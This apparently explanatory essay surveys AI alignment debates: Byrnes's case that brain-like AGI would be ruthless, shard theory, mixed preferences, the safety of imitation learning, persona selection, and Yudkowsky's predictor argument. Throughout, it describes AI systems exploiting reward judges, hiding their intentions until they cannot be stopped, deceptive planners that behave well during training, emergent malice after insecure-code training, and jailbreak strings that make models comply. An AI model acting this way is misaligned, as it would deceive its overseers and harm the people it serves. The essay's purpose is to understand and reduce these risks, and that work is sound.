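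Another idea is to train a second network to score behaviour as good or bad, as chatbot developers do, and use its scores as the reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* Byrnes argues that this works for chatbots because it changes them little. Pretraining has already given the model its behaviour, and the scores only make some of that behaviour more likely. Developers often also add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. If training optimises much harder for the scores, the model learns to produce outputs that the second network wrongly scores highly. Byrnes imagines it printing "bean" over and over, which is useless but harmless.

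A brain-like AGI would start with no useful behaviour, so the reward would have to shape all of it, and light training would not be enough. A learner powerful enough to succeed would also learn to get high scores from the judge, including by exploiting the judge's mistakes. One reader pointed out that trained judges often do well, and that spammers, for example, struggle to get past email filters. Byrnes replied that engineers improved those filters by fixing visible failures one by one, and that this gives little protection against an AI that hides its intentions until no one can stop it.

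Even a good reward function might not produce the goals its designers wanted. A brain-like AI chooses plans using its critic's estimates, and because the critic learns from past rewards, it can misjudge a plan unlike any the AI has tried. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Byrnes considers it a smaller problem for an AI that never stops learning, since the reward function will correct the critic as soon as the AI carries out a bad plan. But some plans can't be undone, such as building another AGI or permanently editing one's own reward function. An AI might also avoid the experience that would change its mind, as people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted.

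### Watching Ahmed in the queue

Byrnes explains human kindness with an example. You see a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. After a few minutes he gets an ice cream, and nobody minds that he was there. You learn that you could join the queue too, and what would happen if you did. You also learn something about what Ahmed wants.

None of this by itself makes you want to join the queue. If you like ice cream, you may well join it, but you already wanted ice cream and Ahmed has only shown you how to get it. In the brain-like design, watching him has improved your world model but added no new desires to your critic.

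Understanding Ahmed's feelings doesn't change this. A hunter can predict what a deer will do by thinking about what it wants and fears, and still shoot it. Byrnes also cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes a man who learned to fake empathy from conversations about it.

Most people do react further when they see Ahmed. If he looks sad, they feel sorry for him. If they look down on the people in the queue, they may find ice cream less appealing. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives, which make other people's feelings and opinions matter to us for their own sake. He thinks we are so used to these drives that we mistake them for a natural result of understanding people. An AI without them would treat a person's suffering as one more fact about the world, useful if it affected the AI's plans.

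The example is a good argument against the idea that an AI will become kind merely by learning a great deal about people. Psychopaths are further evidence against it, since some of them understand others well and care little about them. But the example doesn't show how elaborate the innate drives have to be, which is what the critics' best arguments are about.

A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* suggested that children might absorb kindness from their culture without any reward, much as they absorb grammar. Byrnes answered that no culture has members who are kind and honest only because it has never occurred to them to be otherwise. He argued that people choose how to treat each other every time they meet, and that their choices depend on what they want. The reader largely accepted this but still wondered whether culture shapes people's drives.

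Byrnes guesses that the genome builds compassion and norm-following into the reward function with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. A large part of his research is working out what those lines are. He expects them to differ from the usual reward functions in reinforcement learning, which he calls "behaviorist" because they score only an AI's visible actions and their results. A reward that also depended on the AI's thoughts might distinguish honesty from undetected lying, though he doesn't claim to have written one.

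### Could upbringing do the work?

Shard theory, developed mainly by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, offers a more hopeful account of where human values come from. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, described it as focusing on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that past rewards created and particular situations activate.

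*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives friendship as an example. A person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and seeing the smile activates the person's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell the joke. After this has happened enough times, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve being with friends. Other shards might favour fruit juice or a quiet evening, and the shards compete when the person decides what to do.

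This is a serious challenge because it accepts much of what Byrnes believes. Both sides think that genes can't attach a reward directly to an abstract idea such as honesty. If people still come to value honesty, fairly simple rewards and ordinary learning must be enough. An AI that learns in a similar way might acquire similar values from a suitable upbringing. Its developers would also have more control than any parent, since they could choose both its experiences and its rewards.

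Shard theory also gives a reason to doubt that search exploits any gap in the reward. A person with a friendship shard doesn't look for the easiest way to see smiles. They would refuse a pill that made all their friends grin, because they judge the offer by what they have come to value. The reward system created those values, but maximising reward isn't among them. Byrnes himself says that someone who learns to love a cake wants the cake and not the reward signal. On this view, loopholes in the reward function matter only if the AI runs into them while its values are forming, or comes to value something that leads it to them.

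A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued that a planning AI maximises its own internal estimate of value, so its behaviour depends on which ideas have come to raise that estimate. Keeping promises could be one of them. The reader admitted that a long search might find plans that the AI wrongly counted as keeping its promises, but replied that an AI that made this mistake would plan badly about everything else too. Developers would then need a remedy just to make the AI useful, and the same remedy might make its social goals more reliable.

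Pope argues that evolution could not have stopped rewarding people for eating ice cream, because ice cream did not exist when their taste for sugar and fat evolved. AI developers, by contrast, can choose not to reward their systems for bad actions. Byrnes replies that developers can withhold a reward only when they know that an action was bad, so they could still reward a lie they failed to detect.

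Another reader thought that evolution had simply favoured people who seemed like good allies, and that similar pressure on AIs would produce similar results without copying the details of human brains. This reader added that most of us would do badly if we tried to exploit our friends whenever we could get away with it, because people are good at detecting each other's real intentions.

Byrnes answers that evolution selected the human reward function itself, over many generations. Developers normally write a reward function and leave it alone while the AI learns, so their training would put pressure on the AI's behaviour without giving it new social drives. He also thinks a sufficiently clever ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a kind one. For example, someone who cared only about having many grandchildren could notice if falling in love and being a devoted parent helped,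 and act accordingly. He suggests that evolution gave us love instead partly because genes could not specify a desire for grandchildren, and partly because people plan too poorly for the long term to carry out such a strategy well. A superintelligence might have neither limit.

The friendship example isn't enough to justify optimism. It begins with a reward centre that activates when a friend smiles, so something innate must already make smiles rewarding. An AI without that reaction wouldn't learn to value friendship from the same upbringing. Shard theory weakens the claim that an AI will exploit every gap in its reward function, because the AI's learned values also influence what it tries. But it doesn't show that developers can yet write a reward function that would give an AI good values in the first place.

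Byrnes accepts that upbringing may matter, but this does little to reassure him. He thinks growing up kind might require a human body, community and pace of life, which developers could hardly provide. He thinks there is probably a way to make a powerful AI non-ruthless, since people are encouraging evidence for this, though not proof.

### Habits of cooperation

Matthew Barnett, formerly a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, puts more weight on habit. He argues that in a society with working laws and customs, people learn that hurting others seldom benefits them. They come to regard not hurting others as a moral principle rather than practical advice, so they don't reconsider it each time they have a chance to gain by breaking it. An AI that did well by cooperating in nearly every situation might become cooperative in the same way.

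Byrnes calls it a misconception that an agent with selfish reasons to cooperate in 95 percent of situations will also cooperate in the other 5 percent. He thinks people turn good behaviour into a principle because they already want to fit in and be well thought of by people they respect. Without such drives, an agent would cooperate only when doing so served its interests.

A selfish agent benefits from checking each situation for a chance to profit from betrayal only if checking is easy enough. Suppose betrayal would gain it 100 points in one situation out of 20, and it loses 10 points each time it checks. Checking all 20 loses 200 points and gains 100, so it does better to cooperate without checking. If each check loses only 1 point, checking all 20 loses 20 points and still gains 100. A superintelligence would presumably find checking very easy. The calculation therefore gives some support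 to Barnett's argument about AIs of modest ability, but not about the ones that worry Byrnes most.

The reader who doubted that exploiting friends is worthwhile also thought that maintaining a false story takes a lot of mental effort. Byrnes disagrees, because people easily switch between discussing what a television character is planning and what the actor did in an interview. He thinks lying is tiring because most of us feel bad about it, and a ruthless AI would not.

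Byrnes offers a thought experiment to show that incentives don't explain all kindness. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is snowed in with her daughter Beth, who is certain to die before anyone can reach them. Nobody will ever know how Alice behaves. She could torment Beth out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or comfort her. Byrnes predicts that more than 90 percent of people in Alice's place would comfort Beth. The reader he was answering accepted that parents care for their children, but noted that many grown children choose not to care for their parents. The example is strong evidence that some kindness survives without a reward from society, though a parent's love for a child is an unusually favourable case for his argument.

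Barnett's argument is stronger if the AI has come to value cooperation for its own sake, and Byrnes's account of learning allows for that. An AI rewarded thousands of times for cooperating could come to like cooperating, just as people come to like a cake. But it would keep learning, and if it once tried a betrayal that brought more reward than expected, its critic would rate the next betrayal more highly. The habit of cooperating would last only if the AI never experimented with betrayal, or if it valued cooperation enough to refuse to. People sometimes refuse to try things that might change them for the worse, so Barnett's hope isn't absurd, but it requires the good values to be firmly in place before the AI becomes clever enough to find cases where betrayal brings more reward.

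### A third way of getting results

Many readers questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are the only ways to achieve impressive things. Byrnes conceded that ordinary programming can also achieve them, though he doesn't believe it leads to superintelligence. He said that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess from someone who follows the field, but weak support for a claim about every AI that anyone might build.

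One reader pointed out that people learn from all sorts of surprising observations, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. This is true, and Byrnes's own model of the brain includes such learning. But it would improve the AI's world model without determining how the AI chose what to do. The same reader suggested continuing to train an AI's character for as long as it keeps learning, so that its existing values would guide what it learned next. This proposal is harder to dismiss because it combines several kinds of training. Byrnes doubts that the original character would survive as more and more of the training came from success at the AI's tasks.

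Another reader proposed training a brain-like AI, discarding its motivation system and connecting its learned model of the world to a conventional planning program. Developers could then simulate each plan in the world model to check whether it would kill anyone.

Byrnes asked how they would read the result. He imagined a world model with 10 million unlabelled items and a billion connections between them. In one connection, item 1984357 might imply item 9238572 with a strength of 0.16209. This might mean that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody would know that. A plan would be a list of a few thousand such items. People also consult and revise their world models perhaps five times a second, so human inspectors could not keep up with an AI that worked at the same speed. His reply identifies a real obstacle to reading world models, but it doesn't prove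 that a separate planner must be ruthless. If researchers learned to label the items reliably, the proposal would become much more attractive.

Byrnes's narrower claim is about AIs that learn and plan as brains do. Most of these alternatives describe other kinds of AI, so they matter little to that claim. But they are a reason to be less certain than he is that it applies to every superintelligence.

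### Caring how as well as what

A consequentialist AI can care about more than consequences. Byrnes distinguishes preferences about how the world will be after a course of action, especially long after, from preferences about anything else, such as what happens along the way. Someone who wants to win an election and to campaign honestly has both kinds. Byrnes calls this combination "impure consequentialism", referred to here as mixed preferences.

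Suppose the AI that wants a person to be happy has a 0.99 probability of succeeding by drugging them and a 0.8 probability of succeeding by helping them in ordinary ways. If it counts only the outcome, it will choose the drug. If it also dislikes coercion enough to take 0.5 off any plan that involves force, the drug scores 0.49 and ordinary help still scores 0.8. The AI searches just as hard as before, but for a plan that scores well on both happiness and avoiding coercion.

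Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants its supervisor to end up with power. It might lock the supervisor somewhere safe, seize as much power as possible and hand it over years later. An AI that wants the supervisor to have power throughout would presumably have to remain under the supervisor's control. This second preference is still about the state of the world, but it covers the present as well as the distant future.

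He expects any superintelligence to have some preferences about the future, because wanting ambitious things to happen is the best way to make them happen. He also thinks it could have other preferences, and considers three reasons it might lose them.

An AI that cared only about outcomes might defeat more scrupulous rivals. But Byrnes expects one AI to get far ahead of all the others, and he thinks it could suppress them even if it cared about other things too. The mathematician John von Neumann cared about more than outcomes, as everyone does, yet a million fast copies of him working together could probably prevent a rival from appearing. Anyone who expects many AIs of similar strength would find little reassurance in this argument.

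An AI might also argue itself out of its scruples. Byrnes thinks this worry confuses a preference with a rule that someone obeys reluctantly while looking for exceptions. People who sincerely want to be good friends use their intelligence to be better friends. He is less confident in this reply.

He takes the third reason more seriously. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, and an AI that cared only about reward might earn the most. He thinks this danger is real for any reward function that depends only on visible behaviour, so he is looking for one that doesn't.

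Readers also raised the concern that an AI that objects to committing murder itself might not object to building another AI that commits murder. One compared this to a person who is disgusted by picking up insects but may be happy to let someone else do it. Another replied that integrity is different, since a person of real integrity would want any successor to have it too. Byrnes leaned towards the second view, because someone who builds a robot to murder you is still being a bad friend, but he wasn't sure how well the idea would hold up.

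The balance between the two kinds of preference is also unsettled. A dislike of coercion worth half a point is enough to protect one person in the example above. If the AI thought that coercion would bring a thousand points' worth of good results, the same dislike would have little effect on its decision. One critic complained that Byrnes had never specified how an AI should make such trade-offs, and Byrnes agreed. So although an AI with mixed preferences can be capable without being ruthless, as people can, the idea isn't yet a design for one.

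### Less hopeless than Yudkowsky

Byrnes is a pessimist by most standards. He thinks even a 50 percent estimate of humanity's chance of surviving continued AI development is far too optimistic. But he rates researchers' chance of solving the technical problem higher than Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that superintelligence will probably kill everyone.

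Yudkowsky often compares AI training with human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who use contraception. Byrnes sees two steps where goals could go wrong: evolution shaped innate drives, and those drives shaped what each person wanted. AGI developers would skip the first step, because they could write the innate drives themselves. He thinks this is probably an advantage, although they would still need to know what to write.

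Byrnes is also relatively optimistic because he thinks an AI could have mixed preferences. *Foom & Doom 2* originally presented Yudkowsky as expecting a superintelligence to care only about outcomes, at least by default. Several readers called this a misreading. One argued that Yudkowsky's theory allows an AI to have preferences about the whole course of events, not just the outcome. Byrnes was not convinced, but he added a caveat to his post and said it matters whether the view is correct, not who holds it.

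They also disagree about how precisely an AI's goals would have to match ours. If a superintelligence ran the world for ever according to its own preferences, a small error in those preferences could be disastrous. Byrnes thinks it might instead want to set up a long period of reflection and accept whatever people decided, or to gain power and hand it to some person or institution. He admits that this could end in a permanent dictatorship, but perhaps not in human extinction.

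## Why an imitator of humans might stay human-like

Byrnes's argument for expecting ruthless AI is about AIs that get their behaviour from planning and rewards. He thinks today's language models mostly behave decently because they learned most of their behaviour from human text, and most people aren't ruthless. If so, an AI could become very capable by imitation and keep much of the character of the people it learned from. Whether it would depends on what it acquires along with its skills and how well it imitates people in situations its training text didn't cover.

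### How a prediction becomes an action

Suppose that during pretraining a network reads "the cat sat on the m" and gives the letter "a" a probability of 0.2. (Real models work with longer pieces of text, but letters are easier to follow.) The next letter is "a", so training adjusts the network to raise that probability to 0.25. The network also uses these probabilities to generate text, so it will now continue the phrase with "a" a quarter of the time instead of a fifth. Its behaviour changes without anything deciding that writing "a" would be a good idea. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this the "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour.

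Human predictions don't turn into actions like this, because people copy one another only when a conscious or unconscious desire makes them. After years of working with a colleague, you may know exactly which word they will shout when the printer jams without being any more likely to shout it yourself.

Byrnes connects the mechanism to the word "hallucination", which engineers use when a model makes up a book title, for example. A base model's output is also its prediction of its next input, so a word for seeing things that aren't there fits quite well, although critics say "confabulation" would be more accurate. Byrnes says he doesn't know where the usage came from.

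On his account, human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour the model reproduces. This step needs evidence, because Block's imaginary machine produced sensible conversation without any of the speakers' beliefs. A language model might likewise learn the patterns of human writing without learning anything about the writers.

### Learning about the writer

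The computer scientist Jacob Andreas, in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), argued that a language model learns about the writers of its training text, because this helps it predict what they will write next. He tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. A-authors believed one set of statements, B-authors believed a different set, and O-authors believed everything in both sets, even the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements by one author, whose type was not labelled. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles.

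The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but most of the articles the network generated did not mix the two sets of beliefs at random. Of all the generated articles, 31 percent fitted an A-author, 33 percent a B-author, and 36 percent only an O-author. Andreas could also read the author's type from the network's internal activity partway through an article, with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-articles, it produced A-type statements 89 percent of the time. So the network inferred the author's type and used it to generate the text.

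Real text gave a similar result. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. They found a single artificial neuron whose activity predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favourable. They could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that neuron at a high or low value.

Liking a pair of trousers is much simpler than having a person's values, and the encyclopedia's authors had no aims at all. Andreas claimed only that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and he denied that the models are human-like in general. His examples from a version of GPT-3 were mixed. In one, a character steals a colleague's lunch from the freezer and refills the box from a vending machine to hide the theft, which requires some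 grasp of what each of them knows and wants. In another, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also remembers her always making it for them as a child. Still, the experiments are good evidence that predicting text can teach a model about more than words.

### Simulators and role-play

A model that can write as either an A-author or a B-author is neither of them. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, develops this point by comparing a base model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how everything behaves, including people with goals, but have no goals themselves. Similarly, a base model can continue a saint's letter or a swindler's. On this view, the goals belong to the characters in the text rather than to the model.

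Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, and two co-authors gave a related account in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an example. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot can answer the same questions without having settled on an object. If you ask it to reveal the answer and then regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. The earlier text limits what the character the chatbot is playing could be thinking, but may leave several possibilities open.

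On both accounts, the character is easier to predict than the network that produces it, because we have a lifetime's practice at predicting characters. Both also imply that a base model has no settled character, so forecasting what a chatbot will do requires knowing which character its developers have drawn out and how firmly they have established it.

### Selecting an assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) draws on work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It suggests that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, or characters with stable traits, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

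This would explain a surprising experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained a language model to write computer code with security holes in reply to ordinary requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the model starts by treating the Assistant as 99 percent likely to be well-meaning and 1 percent likely to be malicious. A well-meaning programmer leaves a security hole in 1 percent of answers, and a malicious one in 50 percent. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is

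(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

After a second flawed answer, the probability is 0.96. But if the user asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about it, both programmers would supply it equally often, so the probability would stay at 0.01. Experiments roughly support this: when researchers added such requests to the same training examples, the model didn't turn malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

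Plain statements can shape the character too. Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to reply as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had not trained it on examples of Pangolin doing so.

Researchers at OpenAI also found evidence inside a version of GPT-4o that had turned malicious in this way. They could strengthen or weaken a pattern of activity in the network to get more or less bad behaviour. The same pattern appeared when the network processed quotations from morally dubious characters, which suggests that the training had drawn on a type of villain that the network had already learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may recognise patterns left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger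 than it is.

One of their own tests shows that post-training does more than pick a character for the Assistant's lines, because the Assistant's preferences somehow affected what the model wrote for the user too. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two requests, a puzzle about dice and help with poisoning a city's water supply, and stopped it just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with the result that led to the puzzle 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal chances.

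Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant's character explains everything such a system does, or whether the network might have its own, less human goals. They expect that much more reinforcement learning could make this explanation less accurate, though they hadn't seen that happen during 2025, when developers substantially increased post-training.

### Which people does it imitate?

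If a language model takes its character from text, that character depends on the mixture of characters in the text. Byrnes finds this encouraging on the whole, because people who write kindly are seldom preparing to betray someone. Suppose that of every 100 things a base model might write, 45 are sincerely kind, 5 are kind as part of a trick, and 50 are rude or confused. Developers who reward kindness will get rid of most of the last 50. They will reinforce both of the first two groups because they can't tell them apart, but nine in ten of the kind replies will still be sincere, as they were before training.

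The ratio could be less favourable for an AI character than for a human one, because many AIs in fiction are villains, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and they think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged that goal. They propose adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text as one remedy. In an experiment by Cameron Tice and colleagues, pretraining on more descriptions of well-behaved AIs produced a better-behaved assistant, and descriptions of badly behaved AIs had the opposite effect.

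A human-like imitator isn't necessarily kind. Its training text includes propaganda, bullying and fraud, and if it faithfully imitates a cruel writer, it will be cruel. In an article on how to measure and control a model's character, Anthropic notes that for a brief period xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks.

Much of the training text, such as logs, tables and computer files, isn't a person expressing themselves. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it produced a block of settings from a programming notebook, apparently because it treated the request as a line in such a file. That was a sensible guess about the document, but no human poet would have responded that way.

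### The argument that imitators won't cause extinction

An imitator with human faults might still not threaten humanity's survival. Michael Cohen, at Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter, at Google DeepMind, defend this claim in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an obviously terrible imitation of a person. Since an advanced imitator would presumably imitate well, they think anyone who expects it to cause extinction has a lot to explain.

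Cohen and Hutter answer six explanations of how an imitator of humans could stop being human-like. In one, the AI researcher David Krueger suggested that "do this as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a human would". An imitator might settle on the simpler idea, and the best possible way to achieve almost anything could involve seizing the world's resources first. Cohen and Hutter reply that human data is full of evidence against the simpler idea, because no human has ever planned that way. The chess program Maia supports their reply on a small scale. It learned to predict the mistakes of players at a given level, even though "play the best move" would have been a much shorter description of what chess players are trying to do.

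The essayist Gwern Branwen imagined a model that came to treat its own output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and then acted out the rest. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors don't know how to take over the world. Such an author can write that the AI seized every computer on Earth, but can't supply instructions that would work, and neither could a model that imitated human authors.

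Yudkowsky has raised two objections. The first is that an imitator must contain something that can make plans in order to predict people who make plans, and this part might make plans of its own. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out which emails would get a computer factory built doesn't build the factory unless somebody sends them. Similarly, they argue, a part that works out what a person would plan has no reason to carry out the plan. Yudkowsky's second objection is that a good predictor must decide what to think about. The part that makes those decisions has a goal, accurate prediction, and might seize more computers to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that in training, this part's choices have only affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else, even if it knows a great deal about the outside world.

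In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network might contain a deceptive planner, which has its own goals and behaves well during training so that training won't change it. Cohen and Hutter note that the original argument was about reinforcement learning. In an imitator, another part of the network would have to work out what a human would do, and the planner would only have to approve the answer during training, which they say takes no intelligence. Training would therefore tend to turn the planner into something useful or replace it with a fixed "yes". They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

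Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raises a strange objection that he thinks might be right. A predictor looking for the simplest explanation of its data might consider that intelligent beings elsewhere were broadcasting the data, hoping to insert a deliberate, harmful error later. Cohen and Hutter answer that such beings would have to choose which world to imitate, and that a theory describing this choice directly, without the beings, would be simpler and fit the data just as well.

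These replies are convincing against the claim that a good imitator would probably cause extinction. The positive argument is weaker where it relies on the fact that nobody has taken over the world. Nobody has been able to, so we can't infer what a typical person would do with the chance, and an imitator running as a million fast copies might have that chance. The observation that few people want everyone dead is stronger, but it doesn't address the danger from an imitator of an ambitious dictator, who would want people alive to rule over.

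The argument also covers only systems trained purely to imitate. Cohen and Hutter think reinforcement learners that plan over the long term could well cause extinction, and that regulators should treat the two kinds of system differently. Current chatbots fall between the two. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual penalty for straying far from the base model isn't a reliable safeguard.

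### How small errors grow

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator will imitate well. Even a small error rate can undermine this assumption, because an imitator's mistakes change the situations it faces next. Suppose a car learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver, then steers slightly too far to the right and puts two wheels on the verge. The careful driver was never on the verge, so the recordings don't show how to get back. The car is now more likely to make another mistake, which may put it in a situation even less like those in the recordings.

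Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and each step costs 1 if the imitator does something the demonstrator wouldn't, and 0 otherwise. On the demonstrator's own path, the imitator makes a mistake with an average probability of ε per step. The chance that it leaves the path at some point is then at most ε*T*, and a run that leaves the path can't cost more than *T*. So the expected extra cost is at most

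ε*T* × *T* = ε*T*²

For a task of 100 steps, ε = 0.001 gives a bound of 10 out of a possible 100. If ε = 0.01, the bound is the maximum of 100, so an imitator that is right 99 percent of the time in familiar situations might still fail at the whole task.

The bound describes the worst case, where the mistakes come at the start. If every step is equally risky and the imitator never recovers, the expected cost is about 5 for the smaller error rate and 37 for the larger. Ross and Bagnell also proposed ways to train the imitator over several rounds, gradually passing control to it from the expert, so that it sees some of the situations its own mistakes create. When it is possible to recover from mistakes, this lowers the bound to roughly ε*T*, or 0.1 and 1 in the two cases. Their methods performed better than ordinary imitation on a racing game and on Mario Bros.

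More recordings won't always help. A robot with a stiff wrist can't copy every movement of a human hand, however many it has watched. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that such a learner will inevitably make some mistakes, and argue that it has to interact with its surroundings to deal with them.

Like the car, a language model has to continue from its own earlier output. If it makes a false step in a proof, it must continue from a page that no careful mathematician would have written. Over a document of 10,000 tokens, even an error rate of one in a thousand makes the bound useless. Yet language models can write long documents that make sense. Writing tolerates errors better than driving does, because many next words are usually acceptable and people have written down plenty of mistakes along with their corrections.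 The calculation shows that accuracy on human text can't guarantee that a language model won't go astray, but it doesn't predict that it will.

### An imitator that asks when unsure

An imitator could avoid many of these mistakes by asking the demonstrator what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that does this and a proof that it stays close to the demonstrator under certain assumptions. Earlier proofs required a setting that restarts after each attempt, like a video game. This one also covers a setting that never restarts, where a single mistake could have permanent effects.

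The imitator considers many theories of how the demonstrator chooses and keeps a list of those that fit the evidence best. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any theory on the list gives it. Suppose the list has two theories about what someone will order in a café. One gives tea a probability of 0.7 and coffee 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator orders tea with probability 0.5 and coffee with probability 0.3, and it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.2. When the theories agree, it acts without asking.

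A number α determines how unlikely a theory must be before the imitator stops considering it. If the imitator initially gives the correct theory weight *w*, the probability that it never stops considering that theory is at least 1 − α/*w*. For example, if *w* is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability is at least 99.9 percent. As long as the imitator is still considering the correct theory, its choices get closer to the demonstrator's over time and it queries the demonstrator less often. Any event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. This last result matters most for safety because it applies even to disasters that nobody listed in advance.

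Cohen and colleagues tested the design by having it imitate a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. The clients would leave if it became clear that the choices didn't match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible explanations of how the agent chose. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Most steps needed no recommendation, and it asked for help on about 4 percent of those that did.

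The imitator did far better than the theorems guarantee. One theorem limits the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking. In this example the limit is about 2 × 10^50 if all the theories start with equal weight, but the sum couldn't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. The limit on unlikely events is also very loose, and it tightens extremely slowly as the event becomes rarer for the demonstrator. So the theorems describe the very long run and give no useful guarantee for a task of ordinary length.

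The proof assumes that the correct theory of the demonstrator is among those the imitator considers. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Someone also has to choose α well without knowing *w*, and the demonstrator has to remain available for questions. The results about unlikely events also assume that the world responds the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes an action. Clients who behave differently once they learn they are dealing with a machine would break this assumption.

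Standard language models draw each token from their probabilities, however uncertain the prediction is. They don't compare a list of theories to decide when to hand control to a person.

### Mistakes no person would make

Asking for help also depends on recognising an unfamiliar situation, and language models can go wrong because of things a person would ignore. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are tricks that might also work on a gullible person, but others are strings of apparent gibberish found by computer search. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding such a string to a harmful request could make a model comply. A human assistant who had refused the request would still refuse it with the gibberish attached.

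Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the network that portrays the Assistant, without changing the Assistant's character. They compare this to changing what a character in a story does by getting the author drunk. They explain some odd errors similarly, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, saying that the network is portraying a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do it well. That may be right, but it makes the persona account harder to test, because human-like behaviour is taken as evidence for the account while much of the other behaviour is put down to faults in the portrayal. Either way, anyone relying on the assistant gets the same harmful reply. Knowing the Assistant's character helps to predict how it will respond to an ordinary request, but gives little idea of which string of gibberish will make it act against its principles.

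## Whether imitating humans builds something unlike a human

Failures like these suggest that a network can produce human-like text by a process quite unlike human thought. Yudkowsky thinks we should expect this of any system that learns by predicting people. If he is right, a chatbot's polite behaviour is poor evidence about the process that produces it.

### A harder task than being the writer

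In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text is harder than being the person who wrote it. One of his examples uses a hash, a string of characters that a program computes in an instant from a piece of text. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can recover the text from the hash.

Suppose a web page shows a hash followed by the eight random lower-case letters it was computed from. The author chose the letters, ran the hash program once and put the result first on the page. A language model reading the page has to predict the letters from the hash. There are 26^8 possibilities, or about 209 billion, so finding the right one by trial would take about 104 billion attempts on average. A model that can only guess gets a total penalty of −log(1/26^8), or about 26, while one that could reverse the hash would get almost none. Training would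 therefore reward the ability to reverse the hash, which the author didn't need to write the page.

Lists of numbers and their prime factors are similar. Anyone can multiply 101 by 103 and write down the answer followed by the two factors, but a reader who has seen only 10403 has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky also points out that scientists writing up an experiment only have to report what happened, whereas a predictor has to foresee it. His other example is a slip, which takes no effort to make but can only be predicted by someone who knows the person very well. He concludes that it would be surprising if a network trained to make such predictions ended up thinking as humans do.

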